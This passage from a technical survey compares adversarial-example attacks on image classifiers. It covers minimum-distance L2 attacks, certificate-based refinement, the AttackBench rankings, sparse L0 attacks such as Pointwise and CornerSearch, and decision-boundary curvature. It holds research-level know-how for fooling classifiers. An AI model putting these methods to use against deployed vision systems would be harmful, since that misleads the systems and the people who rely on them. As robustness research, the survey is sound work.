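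The constant λ sets how far from the boundary the search stays. In the two-pixel example, with 3a + 4b − 10 as the lead of the wrong class, the best point is 3.00 from the original when λ = 6, 2.22 when λ = 1 and 2.02 when λ = 0.1. In each round, the attack lowers λ by a quarter and starts from the previous result.

On 1,000 MNIST digits, the LogBarrier attack's mean L2 distance was 1.29, compared with 1.27 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.41 for the Boundary Attack. On a deep CIFAR-10 network, it was 0.121, compared with 0.239 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.111 for the Boundary Attack. LogBarrier had its largest advantage on 500 ImageNet photographs, where the correct class had to drop out of the network's top five. Its mean there was 0.38, compared with 0.42 for projected gradient descent, 0.89 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.55 for the Boundary Attack. But Finlay and colleagues stopped the Boundary Attack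 after 5,000 iterations, far too few for ImageNet, and left the other attacks at their default settings.

They also argue that their attack "easily overcomes" defences that hide gradients, because it starts far from the original and needs the gradient only near the boundary. They tested this by raising the softmax temperature, which shrinks the gradients but leaves the boundary where it was. For L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 98.7% to 54.4%, so the attack missed many adversarial examples that still existed. On MNIST, with a smaller change in temperature, the success rate didn't fall.

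*Boundary Projection*, the attack in *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019), can cross the boundary but is designed to stay mostly on the adversarial side. It first follows the gradient from the original until the label changes. It then multiplies its current distance from the original by a factor γ below 1 to get a target distance. It moves to the nearest point at that distance on the plane where the original class's probability should stay the same, or to the plane's closest point to the original if the plane never comes that close. If a step restores the original label, the attack instead divides the distance by γ and follows the gradient out to this larger distance. γ rises toward 1 during the attack, so the changes in distance become smaller.

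In the two-pixel example, Boundary Projection with γ = 0.95 starts at (2, 1), sets a target distance of 2.12 and moves to (1.77, 1.17). This step shortens the perturbation by 5% and covers 28% of the way along the boundary to the closest point. Brendel–Bethge would move in the same direction here, since in L2 both attacks move toward the point on the plane closest to the original. Brendel–Bethge limits the step length, while Boundary Projection fixes the reduction in distance.

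Zhang and colleagues measured the average L2 distance after rounding every image to the 256 permitted brightness levels. Success rates were 99% or higher unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Attack | Gradient calculations | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 1.94 | 0.56 | 1.70 |
| DDN | 20 | 1.40 (82% success) | 0.63 | 1.18 |
| DDN | 100 | 1.41 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
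| Boundary Projection | 20 | 1.45 | 0.49 (97% success) | 0.35 |
| Boundary Projection | 100 | 1.37 | 0.30 (97% success) | 0.28 |

Boundary Projection is clearly ahead on ImageNet, and DDN is clearly ahead on CIFAR-10 with 100 calculations. DDN is weak with only 20 calculations partly because its perturbation started at length 1 and could grow by only 5% per iteration, which limited it to a length of about 2.7 after 20 iterations. Some MNIST digits probably need a longer perturbation. Carlini–Wagner had far fewer iterations than it normally uses, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

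The way Boundary Projection handled rounding mattered more than the choice among the better attacks. Its average L2 distance on ImageNet was 1.43 when it rounded only at the end, 0.32 when it rounded after every iteration, and 0.28 when it also adjusted each step for the effect of rounding. Any value that changes in a stored picture must change by at least 1/255, so a perturbation of L2 length 0.28 can change no more than about 5,100 values. A colour picture has 268,203 values at 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size of the Inception-v3 network in this test, so at least about 98% of them stay unchanged.

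*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes an attack that deliberately steps back across the boundary. It starts from the original and, like DeepFool, uses gradients to approximate the boundary with the nearest class as a plane. It then finds the points on this plane, within the pixel range, that are closest to the current point and to the original. The next point is a mixture of these two, with at most 10% from the point closest to the original, and goes slightly past the plane. When the attack reaches a wrong label, where DeepFool would stop, it records the example, moves 10% of the way back toward the original and continues from there.

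In the two-pixel example, the backward step from (2, 1) leads to (1.8, 0.9), which has the original label again. Without the slight overshoot, the next mixture is (1.85, 1.11), which is back on the boundary at a distance of 2.16 instead of 2.24. Even without the second point in the mixture, the distance would have fallen to 2.19, so stepping straight back and then returning at a right angle to the boundary already moves the point sideways.

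At the end, the attack searches the line between its best adversarial example and the original for a closer adversarial example. It assumes the wrong class's lead changes at a constant rate along this line. If the wrong class leads by 1 at the adversarial example and trails by 9 at the original, the boundary should be 10% of the way back to the original. The attack checks the estimated point and does this three times in total. It also restarts from random points half as far from the original as the best example so far.

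Croce and Hein measured the share of images that networks still classified correctly when each attack could use perturbations up to a given length. They tested six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five L2 lengths each, and Fast Adaptive Boundary with 100 restarts was best or tied for best in 23 of the 30 cases. It left an average of 35.6% of images correctly classified, or 36.4% with 10 restarts, compared with 45.1% for Carlini–Wagner and 44.9% for projected gradient descent. On a reduced version of ImageNet, projected gradient descent was best in 14 of 15 cases, though only by about 1.5 percentage points on average. Fast Adaptive Boundary has no L0 version.

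| Attack | If the current point is adversarial | If it has the original label |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | gradient step, then a length 5% shorter | gradient step, then a length 5% longer |
| LogBarrier | descent on distance plus barrier | back toward the last adversarial point |
| Boundary Projection | along a plane to a fixed shorter distance | along the gradient to a longer distance |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary | 10% straight back, then onto the estimated boundary | onto the estimated boundary |
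| Brendel–Bethge | along the estimated boundary, with limited step length | onto the estimated boundary, with limited step length |

### Stepping inside a certified radius

Any step in these attacks can lose the adversarial label, so they all have to check for it. A certificate proves that the label stays the same within some radius of an input. Defenders use certificates to rule out adversarial examples near clean images, but an attacker can compute one around an adversarial example and move toward the original by up to the certified radius, with a guarantee of keeping the wrong label.

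Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack on this idea. Most of their tests used randomised smoothing, a vote among noisy copies like Cao and Gong's, but with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the most common label wins a share p₀ of the copies and the runner-up a share p₁, the certified L2 radius is

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₀) − Φ⁻¹(p₁)).

With σ = 0.5, p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. In practice the shares come from a sample, so the calculation uses cautious estimates of them and the certificate holds only with high probability. For two classes, the formula is the same as Ford and colleagues' estimate of the distance to a flat boundary. A radius calculated from exact shares therefore equals the distance to a flat boundary, but is usually smaller than the distance to a curved one.

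The attack uses certificates in two stages. While the label is correct, it follows the gradient and makes each step longer than the certified radius, because no adversarial example can lie within that radius. Once the label is wrong, it moves toward the original by slightly less than the certified radius, computes a new certificate and repeats. Certificates from earlier adversarial points can allow a longer step.

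Suppose the search in the two-pixel example starts at (4, 2) and the certificates are exact. The first radius is 2, so the distance to the original falls from 4.47 to 2.47. The next two steps reduce it to 2.26 and 2.24, and the search ends very close to (2, 1), where a binary search would also end. Every refinement step moves directly toward the original, so the search stays on that line and can't reach (1.2, 1.6). A better direction can only come from the first stage.

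Refinement by certificates is also slow if the line meets the boundary at a shallow angle. For a random direction in n dimensions, the certified radius covers only about 1/√n of the distance to the boundary along the line. For an ImageNet photograph, halving the remaining distance would take around 270 certificates, each requiring many noisy copies of the image, while a binary search halves it with one query. Certificates therefore make sense only after a gradient stage has found a good direction.

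Cullen and colleagues compared the attack with several others on smoothed ResNet-18 networks. Projected gradient descent was the strongest of the other attacks. The table gives median L2 distances over successful attacks, with success rates in brackets.

| Dataset | σ | Certificate-based attack | Projected gradient descent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 2.02 (90%) | 2.17 (91%) | 7% |
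| MNIST | 1.0 | 2.23 (97%) | 2.62 (99%) | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.83 (91%) | 0.92 (92%) | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 1.26 (96%) | 1.46 (99%) | 14% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.14 (63%) | 2.05 (82%) | 44% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.43 (52%) | 3.42 (91%) | 58% |

The gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are believable, since the success rates are similar. The ImageNet medians exaggerate the difference because each leaves out the images on which that attack failed, which are probably harder. The certificate-based attack succeeded on 52% of images, so its median over all images would lie near the longest perturbations it found. Projected gradient descent succeeded on 91%, so its median over all images would be only slightly above the stated one. The certificate-based attack was much faster, however, taking about 5 seconds per image on ImageNet, compared with about 50 for projected gradient descent.

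Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the refined example always keeps the wrong class the search first found, even if another class is closer. The attacker also needs a certified model and either its certificates or the information to reconstruct them. Cullen and colleagues therefore advise defenders to release only the predicted label, since an attacker who knows σ can calculate the radius from the class shares. They also tried the attack on an MNIST network with another kind of certificate, which tracks the range of possible values through each layer. The attack again did better than projected gradient descent, the only other attack in that test.

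### How the attacks rank in AttackBench

The comparisons so far used different networks, settings and budgets, and none included all the attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks under the same conditions. It used five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, most of them with defences, and allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It kept default settings in nearly all cases and recorded the closest adversarial example each attack found, even if the attack returned a different one.

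Their reference is the shortest distance that any attack found for each image, like Scionis and colleagues' attack frontier, so it may still exceed the true minimum. Let dᵢ be an attack's distance for image i, dᵢ* the shortest distance from any attack, and ε₀ the largest dᵢ* in the test set. The definition uses areas under accuracy curves, but for one network it amounts to

score = Σ max(ε₀ − dᵢ, 0) / Σ (ε₀ − dᵢ*),

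summed over the images that the network classifies correctly. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best distance on every image.

Attacks with scores just below 100% can differ noticeably in perturbation size. If ε₀ is 1 and the best distance for a typical image is 0.2, an attack scores 97.5% when its perturbations are 10% longer than the best and 87.5% when they are 50% longer.

The table gives the leading attacks for the two distances on CIFAR-10, with scores averaged over the five networks.

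| Rank | L2 attack | Score | L0 attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DDN | 92.9% | σ-zero | 98.4% |
| 2 | APGD | 92.9% | FMN | 85.3% |
| 3 | APGD, targeted | 92.2% | VFGA | 80.2% |
| 4 | PDGD | 91.7% | PGD-L0 | 66.7% |
| 5 | FMN | 90.8% | PDPGD | 39.3% |

DDN and σ-zero also came first on ImageNet, where σ-zero scored 99.8%. The lead is large in L0, but in L2 the top five attacks on CIFAR-10 are within about two percentage points of each other. APGD is a form of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size. It looks for any adversarial example within a fixed radius, so Cinà and colleagues added a search for the smallest radius at which it succeeds. The targeted version tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result. Cinà also co-developed σ-zero, and Rony co-developed DDN, but the benchmark's code is public, so others can check the ranking.

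Brendel–Bethge is near the bottom of the L2 ranking on CIFAR-10. The version in the Foolbox library scored 30.9% and found adversarial examples for only 38% of the images. Because the attack needs an adversarial example to start from, the low success rate suggests that the software failed to find a starting point for most images. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack follows the boundary. Cinà and colleagues report that the original code crashes if initialisation fails for any image, but they don't explain the Foolbox result. If the successful 38% were typical images, the attack scored about 80% of the possible maximum on them, still less than DDN. It used only 36 backward passes per image on average, compared with DDN's 998.

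The L0 ranking is also inconclusive. Cinà and colleagues ran six L0 implementations, all of them versions of the five attacks in the table, so they tested neither the L0 version of Brendel–Bethge nor Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack.

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in score than two good attacks do. On ImageNet in L2, APGD scored 95.9% in one library and 36.2% in its original code, which used a different loss function by default. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the length of the step, and none of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size. No attack scored 100% for any distance, so Cinà and colleagues suggest combining several attacks.

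## Reducing the number of changed pixels

The L0 distance has no useful gradient because it counts changed pixels, and this count falls only when a pixel returns exactly to its original value. Gradients of the class scores still show how to change the label, but not how to do so with fewer pixels.

The search has to choose a set of pixels and then suitable values for them. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) and *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) both state that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Ruan and colleagues' proof only counts the evaluations that a grid search needs, so it shows only that grid search is slow. The problem is still NP-hard for ReLU networks, whose only non-linear step sets negative values to zero. If every pixel may change, the question becomes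 whether any picture gets a different label, and Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that questions of this kind are NP-complete.

A search that starts from a known adversarial example can cover only the pixels that already differ from the original image. For each of these pixels, an obvious change to try is restoring the original value.

### Resetting pixels one at a time

The Pointwise Attack, which Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, needs only labels:

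1. It adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels fully black or white, until the network mislabels the image.
2. It goes through the changed pixels and resets each one to its original value. If the image stays adversarial, the reset stands. Otherwise the pixel keeps its changed value.
3. It repeats these passes until no pixel can be reset.

Each pass takes one query per changed pixel. Further passes can reset pixels that earlier ones could not, because some of the changes made by noise lower the wrong label's score. Resetting one of those pixels raises the score, so a reset that failed earlier may now succeed. If every change raised the score by a fixed amount, one pass would be enough, because a reset that failed once would fail again with fewer changes left.

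The attack ends at a local minimum that depends on the order of the resets. Suppose three changed pixels contribute 2, 2 and 3 to the score of the wrong class, and a total of 3 is enough to change the label. If the attack resets the third pixel first, the total falls from 7 to 4 and the image stays adversarial. Resetting either remaining pixel would leave only 2, so the attack stops with two changed pixels. Changing only the third pixel would have been enough, but the attack cannot restore that change because it only resets pixels.

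Four of the six possible orders avoid this trap because they reset one of the weaker pixels first. If each run picks its order at random, the chance that ten runs all fail is about 1 in 59,000. Real images have many more pixels and traps, but repeating the attack helps for the same reason. Schott and colleagues ran it ten times per image and kept the best L0 result.

They tested six MNIST classifiers, including a nearest-neighbour classifier and their own analysis-by-synthesis model. The nearest-neighbour classifier returns the label of the most similar training image. The analysis-by-synthesis model learns to generate each digit and picks the class that best reproduces the input. Two of the six classifiers first turned every pixel fully black or white. The table gives medians. MNIST is greyscale, so each pixel is one input value.

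| Classifier | Noise alone, L0 | Pointwise, L0 | Pointwise, L2 | Boundary Attack, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 44 | 9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Convolutional network, black-and-white input | 44 | 11 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 161 | 10 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Adversarial training for L-infinity | 13.5 | 4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 182.5 | 22 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Analysis by synthesis, black-and-white input | 158.5 | 36.5 | 3.1 | 6.0 |

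The median number of changed pixels is 70–94% lower with Pointwise than with noise alone. On the ordinary convolutional network, changing at most nine of the 784 pixels was enough to cause misclassification for half of the digits.

Changing fewer pixels makes the perturbation longer in L2, nearly three times as long as the Boundary Attack's on that network. For the four classifiers that accept grey pixels, the square of the L2 distance is close to the number of changed pixels (4.8² is 23, for example, and 22 pixels are changed), as expected if nearly every pixel that is still changed has moved all the way from black to white or from white to black.

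The L2 ranking is reversed on the two black-and-white classifiers. Changing a pixel has no effect on them unless it crosses the threshold of 0.5, so many of the small changes that the Boundary Attack depends on are useless. After the attack, Schott and colleagues also moved every changed pixel back to the threshold, or to its original value if it hadn't crossed, which halves the size of the change compared with a full flip.

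### Freezing the least useful pixels

Carlini and Wagner use gradients to choose the order. Their L0 attack calls their L2 attack over and over on a shrinking set of pixels:

1. Run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. This gives an adversarial example x + δ.
2. Compute the gradient g of the attack's loss at that example, and multiply each gᵢ by the change δᵢ. The size of the product estimates how much pixel i contributes to the wrong label.
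3. Freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the pixels that are still free, and repeat until it fails. The last success is the result.

(Read literally, the printed rule picks the lowest product including its sign. Useful changes lower the loss and have negative products, so this would freeze the most useful pixel. The explanation beside the formula makes the intention clear.)

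In the three-pixel example, this order removes the two pixels worth 2 and keeps the one worth 3. When the pixels' contributions just add together, removing the smallest first is always the best order. The gradient matters in practice too, because when Carlini and Wagner ignored it and froze the pixel with the smallest change, the result had 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

A second advantage over plain resetting is that the other pixels can change to compensate for the pixel that was reset. In the example with two pixels, where an input is adversarial if 3a + 4b is at least 10, the Pointwise Attack gets stuck at (1.2, 1.6) because resetting either pixel restores the original label. Carlini and Wagner's procedure compares the contributions, 3.6 for a and 6.4 for b, and freezes a at zero. The next L2 attack raises b to 2.5. The new point has an L0 distance of 1, but its L2 distance rises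 from 2 to 2.5.

Running hundreds of L2 attacks per image from scratch would be slow, so each attack starts from the previous solution, which usually needs little adjustment after one more pixel is frozen. This makes the whole procedure about as fast as a single L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though it is still much slower on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner describe the final set of changed pixels as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)". A pixel frozen early never becomes free again, even if it would work well with the pixels that remain free.

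On MNIST, the targeted attack changed an average of 8.5 pixels for the easiest wrong class, 16 for a random one and 33 for the hardest. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 5.9, 13 and 24. Defensive distillation raised the averages for a random class to only 19 on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with the Inception-v3 network, whose input images have 89,401 pixels, the averages were 48 pixels (0.05%) for an untargeted attack, 410 (0.5%) for a random target and 5,200 (6%) for the least likely class.

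Carlini and Wagner count each colour pixel once, but they relax this rule in some comparisons with attacks that count the channels separately. They don't say which rule the CIFAR-10 figures follow.

### Growing a set of pixels from the original

The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack works in the opposite direction, starting from the original image and changing pixels until the network returns the target label. At each step, it computes two sums from the gradients for each pair of pixels. The first, α, estimates how much changing both pixels would raise the target class's score. The second, β, estimates how much it would raise the combined score of all other classes. Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, the attack changes the one with the largest −αβ.

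Two pixels can meet both conditions together even when neither does alone. Suppose changing p adds 3 to the target's score and 1 to the others, while changing q subtracts 1 from the target's score and 3 from the others. Changing both gives α = 2 and β = −2. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs, few enough to search. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner put the work at 2³⁶ per step, so they couldn't run the attack there. When they removed the pair search, the attack's success rate dropped sharply. On MNIST, the better of two versions of the attack changed 45 pixels for a random target, compared with 16 for Carlini and Wagner's own attack.

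Growing a set would solve the three-pixel example immediately because it starts with the pixel worth 3, but it can also choose more pixels than necessary. Suppose the target has to gain 4 points on each of two rival classes. Pixel a gains 3 on both, b gains 4 on one and c gains 4 on the other. A greedy search picks a first because its total gain is the largest, and then still needs both b and c, which would have been enough alone. If the search then tries to reset each of its three pixels, it finds that a is unnecessary, so adding pixels and then pruning them can do better than adding alone.

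CornerSearch, from Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, avoids committing to any pixel. It needs the class scores but no gradients:

1. It changes each pixel alone to its extreme values. These are black and white for a greyscale picture, and the eight corners of the colour cube for a colour picture. This takes 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit and 8,192 for a CIFAR-10 picture.
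2. For each wrong class, it ranks these changes by how far they move that class ahead of the original one, or closer to it. A further ranking covers wrong classes in general.
3. It draws random combinations of two changes from the top 100 of each ranking, then of three, and so on, and stops at the first combination that changes the label. The top change is 199 times as likely to come up in a draw as the hundredth.

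The search draws each combination afresh, so a poor early choice can't trap it. But with 1,000 combinations per ranking and a limit of 50 pixels, an image with ten classes can take up to 490,000 further queries. A pixel that has little effect alone never reaches the top 100, even if it would have a large effect in combination with others.

Croce and Hein compared it with other attacks on one architecture, Network in Network, using 1,000 test images from each dataset. All attacks were untargeted. A pixel counted once, no matter how many of its channels changed. SparseFool minimises the sum of the absolute changes as a proxy for the number of changes.

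| Attack | What it needs | MNIST success | MNIST median | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency Map | gradients | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | gradients | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
| SparseFool | gradients | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| Pointwise, ten runs | labels | 92.4% | 8 | 100% | 3 |
| CornerSearch | scores | 97.4% | 7 | 99.6% | 2 |

The label-only Pointwise Attack comes within one pixel of the best median on both datasets. Its mean on MNIST is slightly lower than CornerSearch's (8.8 against 9.2), but it fails on more digits. All three attacks with access to gradients do worse.

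This comparison probably understates how well Carlini and Wagner's attack works. The attack failed 12% of the time here but never in their own tests. It also needed 44 pixels here, compared with an average of 8.5 in their tests for the easiest wrong class on MNIST. The networks differ, but gaps this large suggest that the software library's version of the attack, or its settings, didn't suit this network.

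For larger pictures, Croce and Hein used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. On 89 photographs of 50,176 pixels each, CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels, while SparseFool changed 101. CornerSearch failed on about 7% of the photographs and took roughly 55 times as long as SparseFool, which failed on none. CornerSearch uses about 400,000 queries just to try every pixel at eight colours.

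A few pixels in extreme colours are easy to see, even if people can still recognise the picture. Ruan and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly all of the 349 participants still recognised digits with up to 44 changed pixels. To hide the changes, Croce and Hein also limit how much each pixel may change according to how much its neighbours vary, and forbid changes in areas of uniform colour. In one photograph, these limits raised the share of changed pixels from 0.04% to 2.7%. They also made the attack less reliable. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch left only 2.2% of pictures correctly classified when it changed ten pixels without these limits, while the best attack with them still left 27.6% after changing a hundred.

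### Mixing two pictures with a mask

The Pointwise Attack can be described as a search over masks. A mask has a 1 for each pixel from the starting point and a 0 for each pixel from the original, and the attack only changes 1s to 0s. In the three-pixel example, the trap is the mask 110, where the last pixel is the one worth 3.

*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) presents SparseEvo, a label-only method that keeps a population of masks. It combines parts of different masks, switches some pixels back to the original, and discards results that lose the adversarial label. A population that contains 110 may also contain 011, and resetting one pixel of 011 gives 001, the best answer. A pixel change dropped from one mask can also return when that mask is combined with another that kept it.

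The mask makes the search much smaller, because each pixel has only two possible values, but it also excludes some good solutions. If the starting point is a photograph of the target class, most of its pixels have moderate colours. Changing a single pixel to full white might be enough to cause the misclassification, while changing it to the photograph's grey value may not be. The smallest mask then changes more pixels than the true L0 minimum. Salt-and-pepper noise has the more useful extreme values, but only one of them is available at each pixel.

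*BruSLeAttack* (2024), by the same three researchers, also mixes two pictures but uses class scores. It takes the replacement colours from a synthetic picture, which doesn't have to be adversarial, and fixes the number of replaced pixels in advance. It then changes which pixels are replaced and updates its estimate of how likely each one is to be useful. It therefore searches for an adversarial example within a given L0 budget, whereas SparseEvo reduces the number of changed pixels in a known one.

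### Replacing the count with something smoother

Gradient attacks can also take their usual gradient steps on the class scores and enforce sparsity separately. Croce and Hein do this in an L0 version of projected gradient descent. After every step, the attack keeps only the k most useful changes and resets all other pixels. It is fast, but the user has to choose k and rerun the attack for each value.

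Matyasko and Chau let the number of changed pixels vary. After each gradient step, their attack sets every change below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones untouched. With a threshold of 0.4, a perturbation of (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.9, 0, 0). In colour images, a pixel keeps its changes in all three channels if the largest of them reaches the threshold. The threshold depends on a weight, which the attack shifts towards misclassification while the label is still correct and towards fewer changed pixels once it is wrong. Matyasko and Chau report that the attack outperformed earlier L0 attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, but in AttackBench it scored only 39.3% on CIFAR-10.

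The leader of that ranking, σ-zero, which Cinà, Villani and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference, replaces the count itself with

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where σ is a small positive constant. Each term is zero for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a large change. With σ = 0.001, for example, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, one of 0.1 as 0.91 and one of 0.01 as 0.09. Unlike the true count, this sum has a useful gradient. It pushes a change of 0.02 toward zero more than 1,000 times as strongly as a change of 0.5, so the attack removes small changes and hardly disturbs the large ones that carry the wrong label. The attack also resets anything below a threshold, which rises while the example is adversarial and falls when it isn't.

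σ-zero starts from the original image, so it doesn't need a known adversarial example. But once it has crossed the boundary, it does the same job as a local search and gives up changes for as long as the label stays wrong. The AttackBench ranking that it leads doesn't include the Pointwise Attack, CornerSearch or SparseEvo.

### Where gradients mislead

That omission matters because L0 gradient attacks can fail badly on networks where simple resetting succeeds. Croce and Hein let attacks change up to 15 pixels in each of 500 MNIST digits, then measured the share of digits that each of four differently trained networks still classified correctly.

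| Training | Pointwise | SparseFool | Projected gradient, L0 | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.6% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 1.6% | 96.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 73.0% | 85.0% | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial, L0 | 55.8% | 63.6% | 74.6% | 39.8% |

CornerSearch fooled the network trained for L-infinity on every digit, although the network would look almost immune to sparse changes if tested with SparseFool alone. Schott and colleagues had already found the same kind of network to be the weakest of the six they tested, with a median of four changed pixels. Brendel and colleagues' gradient attack needed a median of 56 on an MNIST network with adversarial training. A likely reason is that the network treats pixels as either black or white, as Ford and colleagues noticed. Small changes then barely affect its scores, so the gradient gives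 almost no information about the effect of a full flip. Salt-and-pepper noise and CornerSearch try full flips directly.

The other rows show that relying on flips alone is risky. On the network trained for L2, projected gradient descent found many examples that CornerSearch and the Pointwise Attack missed.

Training on L0 examples helped most on CIFAR-10. When the strongest attack could change ten pixels, the network trained this way still classified 46% of pictures correctly, compared with 2.2% for the ordinary network. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 88% to 82%. On MNIST, training on L0 examples was only slightly better than training for L2, with accuracies of 39.8% and 34.0% under the strongest attack on each network.

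### Ruling out small sets of pixels

All these counts are upper bounds. Ruan and colleagues also try to find a lower bound by testing every set of t pixels on a grid of values, first for t = 1, then for t = 2 and t = 3. If no set of t pixels changes the label, the smallest adversarial set must have more than t pixels.

In their experiments, Ruan and colleagues used a grid step of 0.25, which gives four values per pixel. Searching a full-size MNIST digit takes about 3,000 evaluations for single pixels, 4.9 million for pairs and 5 billion for sets of three. They stopped at pairs for full-size digits and searched sets of three only on digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, which takes 79 million evaluations.

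The same calculations also give upper bounds. The method applies the most damaging changes one by one until the label changes, then removes any that were unnecessary, much as the Pointwise Attack does. With single-pixel rankings alone, it changed an average of 2.62 pixels on CIFAR-10, fewer than any other method in their comparison, including Carlini and Wagner's attack. Their definition counts individual input values, but they report the results as pixels. On MNIST, the method changed about as many pixels as Carlini and Wagner's attack and ran 100 times faster. Part of that speed comes from the hardware, since the method ran 38 times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor.

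On the shrunken digits, the upper and lower bounds soon met for most images. The average estimate of how many pixels could change safely was 1.97 after the single-pixel round and 2.1 at the end.

The lower bounds are less secure than the phrase "provable guarantees" in the title implies, because a grid can miss an adversarial value between two grid points. Ruan and colleagues respond that the error is limited because a network's scores can change only so fast. But a guarantee requires a known limit on that rate of change and a grid fine enough to match.

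The proof also has a gap. For each t, the method checks the label only at the point where the original class loses the most confidence, which is sufficient with two classes but not with three. For example, one change might leave the original class at 0.40 and the others at 0.35 and 0.25, which keeps the label the same, while another leaves the original class at 0.45 and one of the others at 0.50, which changes it. The method would check only the first change and wrongly declare the image safe. Checking the labels of all the grid points would close this gap with little extra computation, since the method has already computed their scores.

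The bounds for large networks are much looser. For one photograph on VGG-16, Ruan and colleagues report a robustness of 15 pixels, but they had tested only changes to single pixels. Since 15 is the midpoint of the lower and upper bounds, and the lower bound was 1, the upper bound must have been about 29.

### Does the number of classes set the number of pixels?

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) offer a reason why so few changes are enough. They argue that in a network with m classes, one should expect to reach any target class by changing roughly m input values, however deep the network is. Hamming distance is another name for L0, which here counts individual input values.

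A ReLU network divides the input space into regions within which every class score is a linear function of the input. With m classes, there are m − 1 differences between the target class's score and those of its rivals. Changing m − 1 input values gives as many unknowns as equations, and such a system generally has a solution. One can therefore choose all the differences, including ones that make the target class win. When the path enters a new region, the coefficients change, and one solves the new equations for the same input values and continues.

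This works only if the equations stay solvable along the way and the chosen values can change as much as the solution requires. The second condition is a serious restriction for images. Suppose a classifier has two classes, the wrong class trails by 0.5, and changing a pixel across its full range from black to white closes that gap by at most 0.01. Going by the number of equations, one pixel is enough, but it would have to change by at least 50 times the permitted range. Within that range, the attack needs at least 50 pixels.

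Carlini and Wagner's targeted results fit the estimate roughly on average but poorly at the extremes. With ten classes, reaching a random target class required changing 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, while the hardest target required 33 and 24. With 1,000 classes, a random target required changing 410 pixels, or up to 1,230 input values, and the least likely class required 5,200 pixels. These are upper bounds from one attack, so smaller sets of pixels may exist.

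In untargeted attacks, the number of classes explains very little about how many pixels must change. Only one other class has to score higher than the original, so the attack doesn't need to control all the score differences, and a median of two pixels was enough on CIFAR-10. The six MNIST classifiers that Schott and colleagues tested all have ten classes, but their medians range from 4 to 36.5 pixels. Restricted ImageNet has nine classes and full ImageNet has 1,000, yet the best attacks above changed similar numbers of pixels on both, with a median of 50 in one case and a mean of 48 in the other.

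## The shape of the decision boundary near adversarial examples

A search that minimises the L2 distance ends on the decision boundary or very close to it. The boundary's orientation and curvature there determine whether a small sideways step could still shorten the perturbation.

### Curvature and its sign

At a smooth point of the boundary, n − 1 independent directions run along the surface, at right angles to the normal. The plane containing one of these directions and the normal cuts the boundary in a curve. Close to the point, this curve almost coincides with a circle, and the curvature in that direction is 1 divided by the circle's radius. A tight bend therefore has a high curvature, and a flat boundary has a curvature of zero.

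A decision boundary can bend strongly in one direction and not at all in another, like the side of a drum. Its principal curvatures at a point are its curvatures along n − 1 perpendicular directions tangent to the boundary, where n is the input dimension. These directions include those of highest and lowest curvature, and the principal curvatures determine the curvature in every other tangent direction. A boundary point of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 principal curvatures.

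Curvature here is positive where the boundary wraps around the original input and negative where the adversarial region bulges toward it. The disc of radius 1 in the earlier examples has a curvature of −1. Researchers compute curvature from the difference between two class scores, and swapping the classes reverses the sign, so the convention can differ between papers.

### When a sideways step shortens the perturbation

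Suppose a search has reached a boundary point at distance D from the original, and the normal there passes through the original. The search moves sideways by a small amount u and stays on the boundary. On a flat boundary, the new point would still be D away from the original, measured along the normal. With curvature k, it is closer by about ku²/2. The squared distance is therefore

u² + (D − ku²/2)² ≈ D² + u²(1 − kD).

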